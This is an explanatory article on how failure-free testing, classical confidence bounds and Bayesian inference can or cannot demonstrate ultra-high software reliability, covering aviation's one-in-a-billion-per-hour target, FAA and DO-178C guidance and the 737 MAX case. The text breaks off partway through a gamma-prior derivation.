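# Demonstrating ultra-high reliability from failure-free testing and conservative Bayesian inference

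## Failure rates, testing and degrees of belief

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to estimate this. For most machines, the evidence is a record of past failures. A manufacturer might run a thousand pumps, count the ones that break and calculate a failure rate. Safety-critical software, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, is harder to assess because engineers want it to fail so rarely that a test of any practical length should show no failures. They then have to reason from failure-free operation, a period of testing or use in which nobody observed a failure.

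In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask how confident anyone can be about the future of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Roughly, those hours are good evidence against a rate of one failure every hundred hours, but almost no evidence about whether the rate is one in a million hours or one in a billion.

### Fixed faults and random inputs

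A system's failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, or per mile for a vehicle. Ultra-high reliability means a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. The usual example, one in a billion per hour, comes from civil aviation.

Software fails because of design faults, not physical wear. These faults are present from the start and cause failure whenever certain inputs arise. If a program fails once on an exact combination of inputs, internal state and timing, it will fail on that combination every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) report in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that newcomers therefore often ask why anyone should describe software with probabilities.

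Suppose an automatic landing program miscalculates only when the wind changes direction in the same tenth of a second as the altimeter drops a reading. It miscalculates every time this happens. But nobody knows that this combination matters, since anyone who did would fix the fault, and nobody can predict when it will next occur. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, pointed out that the engineers' term "systematic failure" describes how a fault produces a failure. The timing of failures in service is as uncertain for software as for hardware.

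A program's failure rate is defined only for a particular use. The operational profile describes that use by listing the inputs the system receives and how often each occurs. The rate changes with the profile, even when the code stays the same. Littlewood gives the example of an operating system that runs reliably at one site and badly at another.

Not everyone in the field accepts this way of talking. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, the engineer Nick Tudor granted that the environment is almost certainly random but held that the software is not, and so has no "reliability". Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair" instead. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, noted that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics,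 accepts statistical techniques for software, while DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, rejects them. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's counterexamples break the conditions a process must meet before it can be modelled as a Bernoulli process, which is a run of independent trials with the same chance of failure on each. Determinism in the code seems a weak objection, since the model puts all the randomness in the inputs. It is much more useful to ask whether a real system meets the model's conditions.

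### From inputs to hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, set out the standard model. A control program runs in a loop. It reads its inputs, computes an output and starts again, commonly 10 to 100 times a second. Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input, and assume that p stays constant and that each input is independent of the others. The chance that n inputs in a row all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

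P(at least one failure in n inputs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the binomial model, the same arithmetic as tossing a heavily weighted coin n times. To bring in time, let K be the number of inputs per hour, so that t hours of operation contain n = Kt inputs. Since p is tiny and n is huge, an exponential curve matches the binomial result almost exactly:

P(at least one failure in t hours) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

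The product Kp is the failure rate, which engineers usually write as λ.

Butler and Finelli consider a system that receives 10 inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. The system receives 360,000 inputs in that time, so its failure probability per input can be at most p = 10⁻⁹ / 360,000 = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. At 36,000 inputs an hour, that is an hourly rate of 10⁻¹⁰, ten times as strict as the more familiar 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would allow 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. Authors often switch between "per mission" and "per hour", so it is worth checking which one is meant.

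This reasoning depends on p being constant. If p varied over a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each phase, which Butler and Finelli note would take even more testing. Littlewood and Strigini observed, for example, that safety-related failures in flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

By the exponential formula, a system with failure rate λ per hour has probability e^(−1000λ) of running for 1,000 hours without failing.

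| True failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 hours | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1 per million hours | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 per billion hours | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

A system that fails every hundred hours on average would almost never pass, while one that fails every thousand hours would pass more than a third of the time. Systems that fail every million hours or every billion hours would both almost always pass, so a failure-free result cannot distinguish them.

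Some systems act only when something else goes wrong. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may sit idle for months, and that idle time gives little evidence of its reliability. Engineers therefore rate these systems by their probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it must act. The binomial formula applies directly, with demands in place of inputs. The usual example is the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, its original requirement was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. When the experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure, a review of the whole plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough.

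All of this assumes that failures can be recognized when they happen. The oracle is whatever decides whether a given output was a failure. It could be an engineer reading logs, a second program, or a simulator that checks whether the aircraft would have stayed in the air. An oracle needs a definition of failure, and departure from the written specification is a poor one because specifications can be vague or wrong. In their 2000 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argued for defining failure by its effect on the user. For a writer who loses an article, for example, the effect is the same whether the cause was a bug in the word processor or a manual that left out a side effect.

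Such doubts have become more important. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by how far engineers can trust the oracle and the test harness, the equipment that feeds inputs to the system.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

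Even someone who knew a system's failure rate exactly could not predict when it would next fail. Bishop and colleagues call this aleatory uncertainty, or "uncertainty-in-the-world". A real assessor is also uncertain about the rate itself, which is epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited test cases drawn from the operational profile and a perfect oracle, an assessor could estimate the pfd as precisely as they liked, reducing the epistemic uncertainty towards zero without changing the aleatory uncertainty.

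Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system has to consider both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and the epistemic part can easily dominate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a shutdown system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the pfd is 0.01. The assessor's probability of failure at the next demand should then be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the 10% chance that the pfd is 0.01.

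Longer testing reduces only some of the doubt. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ if the oracle is perfect and the test demands follow the operational profile. In practice an assessor is never certain of either condition, and Bishop and colleagues concede that the resulting loss of confidence is hard to quantify and likely to need expert judgement.

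### Confidence bounds and posterior probabilities

Statisticians can derive a number from a failure-free test in two ways, which often give similar values with different meanings.

The classical method finds the failure rate above which a failure-free test would be implausible. Setting e^(−1000λ), the probability of no failures in 1000 hours, equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 0.003 per hour, or about one failure every 330 hours. Dividing three by the hours of testing gives the same result, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". This rate is the 95% upper confidence bound, the largest failure rate that the test results do not reject at that confidence level. An engineer who quotes it is claiming that, if the true rate were any higher, a test of this length would produce at least one failure more than 95 times in 100.

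The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that the failure rate is below 0.003, although people often read it that way. In classical statistics the true rate is fixed but unknown, and the 95% refers to many imaginary repetitions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini called this interpretation "rather contrived". The confidence level is still useful in practice because it caps what Butler and Finelli's appendix calls the consumer's risk, the probability of accepting a bad system.

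The Bayesian approach treats probability as degree of belief. The assessor starts with a prior, their beliefs about the failure rate before seeing the test results, and ends with a posterior, their beliefs after taking the results into account. To calculate the posterior, the assessor multiplies the prior belief in each candidate rate by the probability of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

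Suppose the failure rate is either one per thousand hours or one per million hours. From the table, the chance of running a thousand hours without failure is 0.368 at the higher rate and 0.999 at the lower. An engineer who starts with 50% belief in each rate ends with a belief of 0.4995 / (0.4995 + 0.184) = 73% in the lower one. A colleague who starts with only 1% belief in the lower rate ends with 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.3642) = 2.7%. Both would quote the same upper confidence bound from this test, but the first now thinks the system is probably very good and the second thinks it almost certainly is not. The posterior gives the probability that the system is good enough, which is what people want to know and which the confidence bound does not provide. To calculate it, someone has to state a prior and defend it.

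Could an assessor avoid this by starting from ignorance? Littlewood and Strigini tried, with a flat prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ failure-free hours, the posterior probability of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%. The chance of a further 9,000 is 10%, and the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. With this prior, the posterior probability that the rate is below 0.003 per hour is 95%, the same as the classical confidence level, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. Littlewood and Strigini expect the classical and Bayesian answers to agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor has very strong prior beliefs.

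They admitted that the flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about how a system was built. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. One prior that gives this result puts the chance at 45.8% before the test, and the 1,000 hours raise it only to 50%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior, and the other priors they examined had the same defect.

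### Achieving a low rate and demonstrating it

This arithmetic does not limit how reliable a system can be. A program with no design faults has a software failure rate of zero, whether or not anyone has tested it. There is decent evidence that some real systems have reached very low failure rates. In 2000, Littlewood and Strigini cited estimates of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems, and tentative figures between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for some avionics software. They also reported that AT&T's 4ESS telephone switches had been out of service for less than two hours in forty years.

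Engineers had those figures only after very long periods in service, but the assurance is needed before an aircraft carries passengers or a reactor starts up. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that even if the best design practice achieved such a rate, "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had seen a great deal of use.

Expert judgement made in advance is sometimes right. Littlewood observed that the service records of recent civil aircraft had confirmed the safety claims made before they flew, but he also mentioned the loss of the Ariane V rocket, where engineers no less competent got it wrong.

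## Where aviation's one-in-a-billion-per-hour target came from

The target of one failure in a billion flight hours came from British regulators, who were deciding in the 1960s how to certify Concorde. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the official American account of what they did.

In the early years of aviation, regulators used a "single fault" test, which checked that an aircraft could still land if any one part failed. This became less adequate as aircraft gained more systems they could not fly without. Designers then also had to decide which combinations of failures were too unlikely to matter, and a numerical limit gave them a way to do it.

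### Dividing up the accident rate

The derivation in the FAA's appendix has four steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so the systems' share was 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 different system failures that could each destroy it.
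4. Each of these gets an equal share of the allowance: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The Concorde standard itself stopped at step 2. It limited all catastrophic system failures together to 10⁻⁷ per hour and set no figure for each one. Manufacturers would then have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the FAA calls "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". The last two steps avoided this, and they entered the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the general code for British aircraft. (The FAA credits the Civil Aviation Authority with all of this, though the Air Registration Board was still publishing the British requirements in 1971.)

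An article from the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a worse safety record than the FAA's account does. It puts the systems' 10% share at four accidents per 10 million hours, which implies about four severe accidents per million hours overall. Regulators then set the objective at one per 10 million hours because they thought an objective should improve safety. This was a fourfold improvement, whereas the FAA's account has regulators asking systems only to do no worse than their existing share. Both accounts then divide 10⁻⁷ by 100 to get 10⁻⁹.

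The usual British reference for the target is *Systematic Safety*, a book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that the Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. In an engineering mailing-list thread titled *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one contributor cited its fourth chapter and said the figure came from about three decades of post-war experience. He was correcting a colleague who thought someone had calculated it in 1988 from the flying hours of a popular aircraft type, and who vaguely remembered an assumption of ten failure conditions instead of 100.

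Of the four inputs, only the accident rate came from counting accidents, and the regulators rounded it to the nearest power of ten. The 10% was a rough estimate. The 100 was an assumption, and the FAA's appendix calls the conditions "theoretical". The equal split was a convention that made certification simpler. There is no engineering reason for a total loss of hydraulic power to be exactly as likely as a total loss of flight instruments.

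The total accident rate depends heavily on the assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, they would add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, as much as the entire accident rate in step 1. With ten, the total would be 10⁻⁸. Real conditions are presumably not all at the limit, so the actual total is probably lower than such a sum, but the target does not guarantee any particular accident rate.

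### How the figure entered American and European guidance

The regulation behind the target is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large airplanes. Since 1970 it has required manufacturers to consider multiple failures as well as single ones. It requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in an advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply and has no legal force of its own.

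The first version of the circular, the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (7 September 1982), defined extremely improbable events as having a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, and as "so unlikely that they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgement required considering them. The next version, *System Design and Analysis* (21 June 1988), gave a more testable definition, describing them as events that nobody anticipates during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type. The FAA replaced the 1988 version on 30 August 2024.

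The 2024 revision accompanied a new FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardized the criteria for assessing systems across the airplane, including flight controls and engines. According to the WTO's *Aviation system safety* notice, the FAA published the rule on 27 August 2024, and it took effect on 26 September.

American and European authorities aligned their guidance in the 1980s, and a working group later recommended further changes. According to the 2024 rule, as quoted in a NIST record, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already adopted those changes in the first issue of CS-25, its code for large aeroplanes, on 17 October 2003. In the European text, as the training company Sassofia (2024) reproduces it, 1 × 10⁻⁹ is an upper limit on the average probability per flight hour, which gives "an approximate probability value" for the term "extremely improbable".

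The values have not changed since Concorde. The FAA justifies keeping them on the grounds that aircraft built under this combination of fail-safe design, judgement and numbers have been acceptably safe in service. That record is evidence for the whole approach, but much weaker evidence that the specific figure is right.

### The scale of severity and probability

The 10⁻⁹ limit is the strictest point on a scale. Manufacturers first decide how bad each failure condition would be, and that classification determines how rare it must be. The limits in the 2024 circular are:

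| Class | Effect | Term in the regulation | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

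Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. Because the limit is worded as "on the order of", a calculated value up to three times the limit can still be acceptable for a catastrophic condition.

The limit applies to each failure condition, meaning a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever caused it. It does not apply to individual components, so a pump can fail once in 100,000 hours if there are good backups. It does not apply to the whole aircraft either, and the FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals.

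To get the average probability per flight hour, an analyst calculates the probability that the condition occurs during a flight of average length, then divides by the number of hours in that flight. If the crew uses a function only for landing, all its risk may fall in the last few minutes, but the average spreads that risk over the whole flight. For a function that operates only in a specific phase of flight, the 1982 and 1988 circulars instead called for the risk during that phase.

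Meeting the target is also not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The circulars allow a narrow exception where engineers can agree that a particular failure is not a practical possibility. On this exception, the FAA wrote in 1988 that service experience in which the failure has never occurred "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

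### How manufacturers calculate such a small number

No manufacturer could run a test long enough to observe a rate of 10⁻⁹. Analysts instead combine the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure. The 2024 circular has an example based on a 2.5-hour flight:

- Component A fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its chance of failing during the flight is 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.
- Component B fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody would notice until a check that happens every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³.
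- A catastrophe needs both failures, so its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour.

This is well within the limit, but the FAA marks the combination as non-compliant. Under the 2024 rule, when two failures together would be catastrophic and one can stay hidden, the chance that the hidden one is already present should not exceed one in 1,000. Here it is four in 1,000. An aircraft with a hidden failure is one more failure away from disaster, even if the average risk across the fleet is low.

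The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA reported in 1982 that mistakes about independence were the most common difficulty in the analyses that manufacturers submitted. Two systems might rely on the same electrical supply or cooling. If a shared cause disables both components once in every 10 million flights, the true probability is about 10⁻⁷ per flight, 100 times the calculated value, even when both component rates are correct.

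The probabilities in a safety assessment are outputs of a model. Tye and Lloyd's *Is it Safe?* (1981) described the methods as "generally quite simple". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which failures to include and whether they are connected.

### What the limit means for a fleet

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. If each aircraft has a system that fails at this rate, the chance of at least one such failure over the fleet's 30-year lifetime is about 0.1.

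The calculation is easy to reconstruct. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a probability of about 0.1 of at least one failure requires 0.1 / 10⁻⁹ = 100 million flight hours. For 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that is about 3,300 hours per aircraft per year, or nine hours a day, which is plausible for an airliner. The exact probability is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the requirement is not unreasonable, since an aircraft has many such systems. If all 100 conditions in the British derivation were at their limits, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the same fleet's lifetime would be 100 × 0.1 = 10. The limit applies to each condition separately, so a type of aircraft can meet it for every condition and still be likely to have catastrophic failures, even though any one condition at 10⁻⁹ will probably never occur.

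### Why the number leaves out software errors

The calculations above cover parts that break but not mistakes in the design, partly because of how the FAA defines a failure. In its 2024 circular, a failure is an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, while an error includes a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA notes that errors can cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". A design fault in software therefore counts as an error.

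The exclusion of software errors goes back to the first circular, in 1982. The FAA was already worried about such errors in digital avionics, but it wrote that neither it nor the industry had identified a valid method for calculating how probable they were. It directed manufacturers to DO-178, a software standard developed by RTCA, an American technical body for aviation electronics. In 1988 it stated the reason more strongly, writing that it was not feasible to assess "the number or kinds of software errors, if any ..." after development and testing.

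The component method has no obvious equivalent for software. A manufacturer can estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of valves that wear out at different times, but every copy of a program has the same faults. Exhaustive testing could in principle solve this problem, but the FAA considers it impossible for complex systems if nobody can determine all their states, or impractical if it would take too many tests.

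DO-178 therefore sets objectives for how people develop and check the software, a general approach called development assurance. Developers define the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be, and a software level records the degree of rigour. The current version, DO-178C, states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor). A safety analyst therefore cannot enter 10⁻⁹ as a program's failure rate in a fault tree just because it was developed to the most demanding level.

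Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wrote that DO-178B, the previous version, required a demonstrated dangerous failure rate of at most one in a billion hours for the device running the most critical software. That doesn't fit the FAA's circulars, which had referred software to DO-178 because nobody could calculate such a rate for it. Ladkin may have combined the software requirements with the 10⁻⁹ analysis, which the device's hardware does have to satisfy. He advised people to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

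Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from the numerical requirements when engineers treat the other risks numerically. The FAA's position is defensible as an admission of ignorance, but readers of a safety assessment may mistake 10⁻⁹ for the probability of the catastrophe, when it is only the probability that hardware failures cause it.

The omitted software contribution could easily be larger than the hardware figure. Suppose the hardware analysis gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the program has a fault that causes the same catastrophe once in a million hours. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the hardware figure. Assigning a software level does not establish whether a rigorous development process justifies much more than 99% confidence that the program has no such fault.

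### Assumptions about pilots and the 737 MAX

Safety assessments also leave out the probability of pilot error. The FAA wrote in 1982 that if an evaluation showed that a properly trained crew could be expected to deal with a failure, the resulting failure condition "has been prevented". The calculation then gives the crew's success a probability of one. The FAA kept this approach in its 1988 circular, which said that numerical estimates of crew error were not feasible and allowed full credit for the crew performing reasonable tasks correctly.

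Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, showed what can happen when such an assumption is wrong. Together they killed 346 people. Both aircraft had MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer. On both flights it did so repeatedly, in response to false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

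The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment in a September 2019 report. Boeing had classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement and counteract it. It had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that triggered MCAS on the accident flights. That failure also set off a stall warning and several other alerts. The accident crews therefore faced a much more confusing situation than Boeing's test pilots had, and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

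That classification determined how much scrutiny the design received. A major condition must occur less often than about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, but the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition does not apply to it, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, dependence on one sensor would have been unacceptable at any failure rate.

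In a hypothetical case where a sensor fails in this way at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the rate of crashes is zero if crews always recover. If they fail to recover one time in 100, it is 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the catastrophic limit. The mistake was in the assumption about the pilots, so better data on the sensor would not have exposed it.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Following one of the act's instructions, the 2024 circular emphasizes that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognize a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should consult pilots and human-factors specialists. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds wrongly or not at all. However, the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability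 on crew error. If the warning seems recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can still assume that the crew responds successfully.

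## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

The FAA left software errors out of its probability calculations because it knew of no valid way to estimate them. An alternative is to run the finished program on realistic inputs and see whether it fails. Such a test can support a numerical reliability claim, and a short calculation shows how long the test must be.

### The rule of three

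In the binomial model, a system that fails on each demand with probability p has a probability (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n demands without failing. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand as 3/n after n failure-free demands. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the rule gives 0.003 and the exact bound is 0.00299. After 30, the rule gives 0.1 and the exact bound is 0.095. The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative.

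Doctors use the same rule, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical researchers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate among more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% at 95% confidence, but cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

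Changing the confidence level changes only the numerator. For 99% confidence, the probability on the right-hand side is 0.01, and since ln(0.01) = −4.605, the bound becomes 4.6/n.

Observed failures also change it. Let m be the expected number of failures during the test, which is np for n demands or λt for t hours. The chance of no failures is e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). An engineer who saw one failure asks how large m could be before a result that good, meaning one failure or none, had only a 5% chance:

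e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. With two failures, the bracket gains the term m²/2 and the bound is about 6.3/n.

| Failures observed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 / n | 3.0 / n | 4.6 / n |
| 1 | 3.9 / n | 4.7 / n | 6.6 / n |
| 2 | 5.3 / n | 6.3 / n | 8.4 / n |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more failure-free testing, while making the reliability target ten times stricter takes ten times as much.

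### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

The same numbers give the hours of failure-free operation needed to support any claimed failure rate. The last two columns of this table convert the 95% figure into calendar time, first for a single copy running continuously, then for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Target rate per hour | Hours for 95% | Hours for 99% | One copy | 1,000 aircraft |
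|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

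For aviation's target of one in a billion, a whole fleet would have to fly for a thousand years without a failure, and it would have to do so before anyone certified the aircraft. Some targets are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours, which would take three trillion failure-free hours to support. (Developers of autonomous vehicles usually count miles instead of hours, but the multiples are the same.)

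Less ambitious targets are difficult too. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives these multiples for users of the IEC 61508 standard. The standard's required failure rates for continuously operating functions range from 10⁻⁵ per hour at the lowest safety level to 10⁻⁸ at the highest. Even the lowest level therefore needs 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

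Those hours must all come from the same version of the software. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating critical systems, gives this as a reason why 500,000 hours of usable evidence are hard to collect. A supplier that releases an update every year needs at least 35 copies running continuously to collect 300,000 hours on one version.

### Good systems can fail the test

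The rule of three protects the customer, but the developer worries that a system good enough to use might fail during the test by bad luck. Butler and Finelli call this the producer's risk.

The 95% test is just long enough that a system exactly at the target rate passes only 5% of the time. A system ten times better than the target averages 0.3 failures over a test of that length, so it passes with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must be about 58 times better than the target.

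Testers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test and allowing a failure or two. Each test in the next table gives the customer 95% confidence that the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is met.

| True failure rate | No failures allowed (3.0 billion hours) | One allowed (4.7 billion) | Two allowed (6.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 5% pass | 5% pass | 5% pass |
| Half the target | 22% | 31% | 39% |
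| A tenth of the target | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| A hundredth of the target | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A failure-free test is the shortest test that can support a given reliability claim, and also the most likely to reject a good system. Allowing one failure cuts the chance of rejecting a system ten times better than required from 26% to 8%, but requires 58% more testing.

Butler and Finelli worked through a test to distinguish a system that fails once in 10 billion hours on average from one that fails once in a billion. They allowed a 5% chance of rejecting the better system and a 1% chance of accepting the worse one. Testers wait for the third failure and accept the system only if the total running time by then exceeds 8.18 billion hours. For the better system, the third failure comes after 30 billion hours on average, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies on test.

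### Running many copies at once

The simplest way to shorten a test is to run several copies. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this helps with a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. They asked how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system that only just met this requirement:

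| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These test times are for a target of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. Demonstrating the more familiar 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of failure-free testing on each of 10,000 copies. That is still too long, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

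Adding up hours across copies also assumes that the failure rate stays constant while a copy runs. Without that assumption, hours from short runs are good evidence only about short runs. For example, if a counter overflow crashes a program after 200 days of continuous running, a thousand copies that each run for 30 days would accumulate 720,000 failure-free hours without revealing the fault.

### Systems that testers can run faster than real time

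Butler and Finelli thought testing could demonstrate very low failure rates for one kind of system. If a system receives inputs rarely and each test takes a fraction of a second, testers can simulate years of use in a day.

The average time to the first failure is the time per test divided by p, the failure probability per input. A system that receives few inputs per hour can have a higher p and still meet the same hourly target, so it needs fewer tests. For the same 10-hour requirement, and assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, they found:

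| How often the system receives an input | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

In the last row, the input arrives once a month, so a 10-hour mission contains about 0.0137 inputs on average. The failure probability p can therefore be as high as 10⁻⁹ / 0.0137 = 7.3 × 10⁻⁸, or one failure in about 13.7 million tests. Running that many tests takes 16 days at a tenth of a second each. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long, or 48 days.

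Butler and Finelli regarded the table as optimistic. Testers cannot lower a system's input rate, and a flight control computer needs ten or more inputs a second. Systems with infrequent inputs also tend to do more work on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is probably too short. Testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli concluded that the exception is real but covers few of the real-time control systems they were writing about. It covers emergency shutdown systems fairly well, as long as their demands are quick to simulate.

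### Starting without prior knowledge

The calculations so far use classical confidence bounds. The Bayesian counterpart, Littlewood and Strigini's flat-prior formula, gives the probability of further failure-free hours after a failure-free test.

They derived it from a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. It suits failure rates because it is easy to update with test results. If the prior is Gamma(a, b) and the system fails x times in t₀ hours, the posterior is Gamma(a + x, b + t₀), and the expected failure rate moves from a/b to (a + x)/(b + t₀). The assessor's prior belief counts roughly as b hours of earlier experience, to which the test adds t₀ hours.

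To get the chance of surviving another t hours, the assessor averages e^(−λt) over all the rates that remain possible, weighted by the posterior. After a failure-free test the result is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

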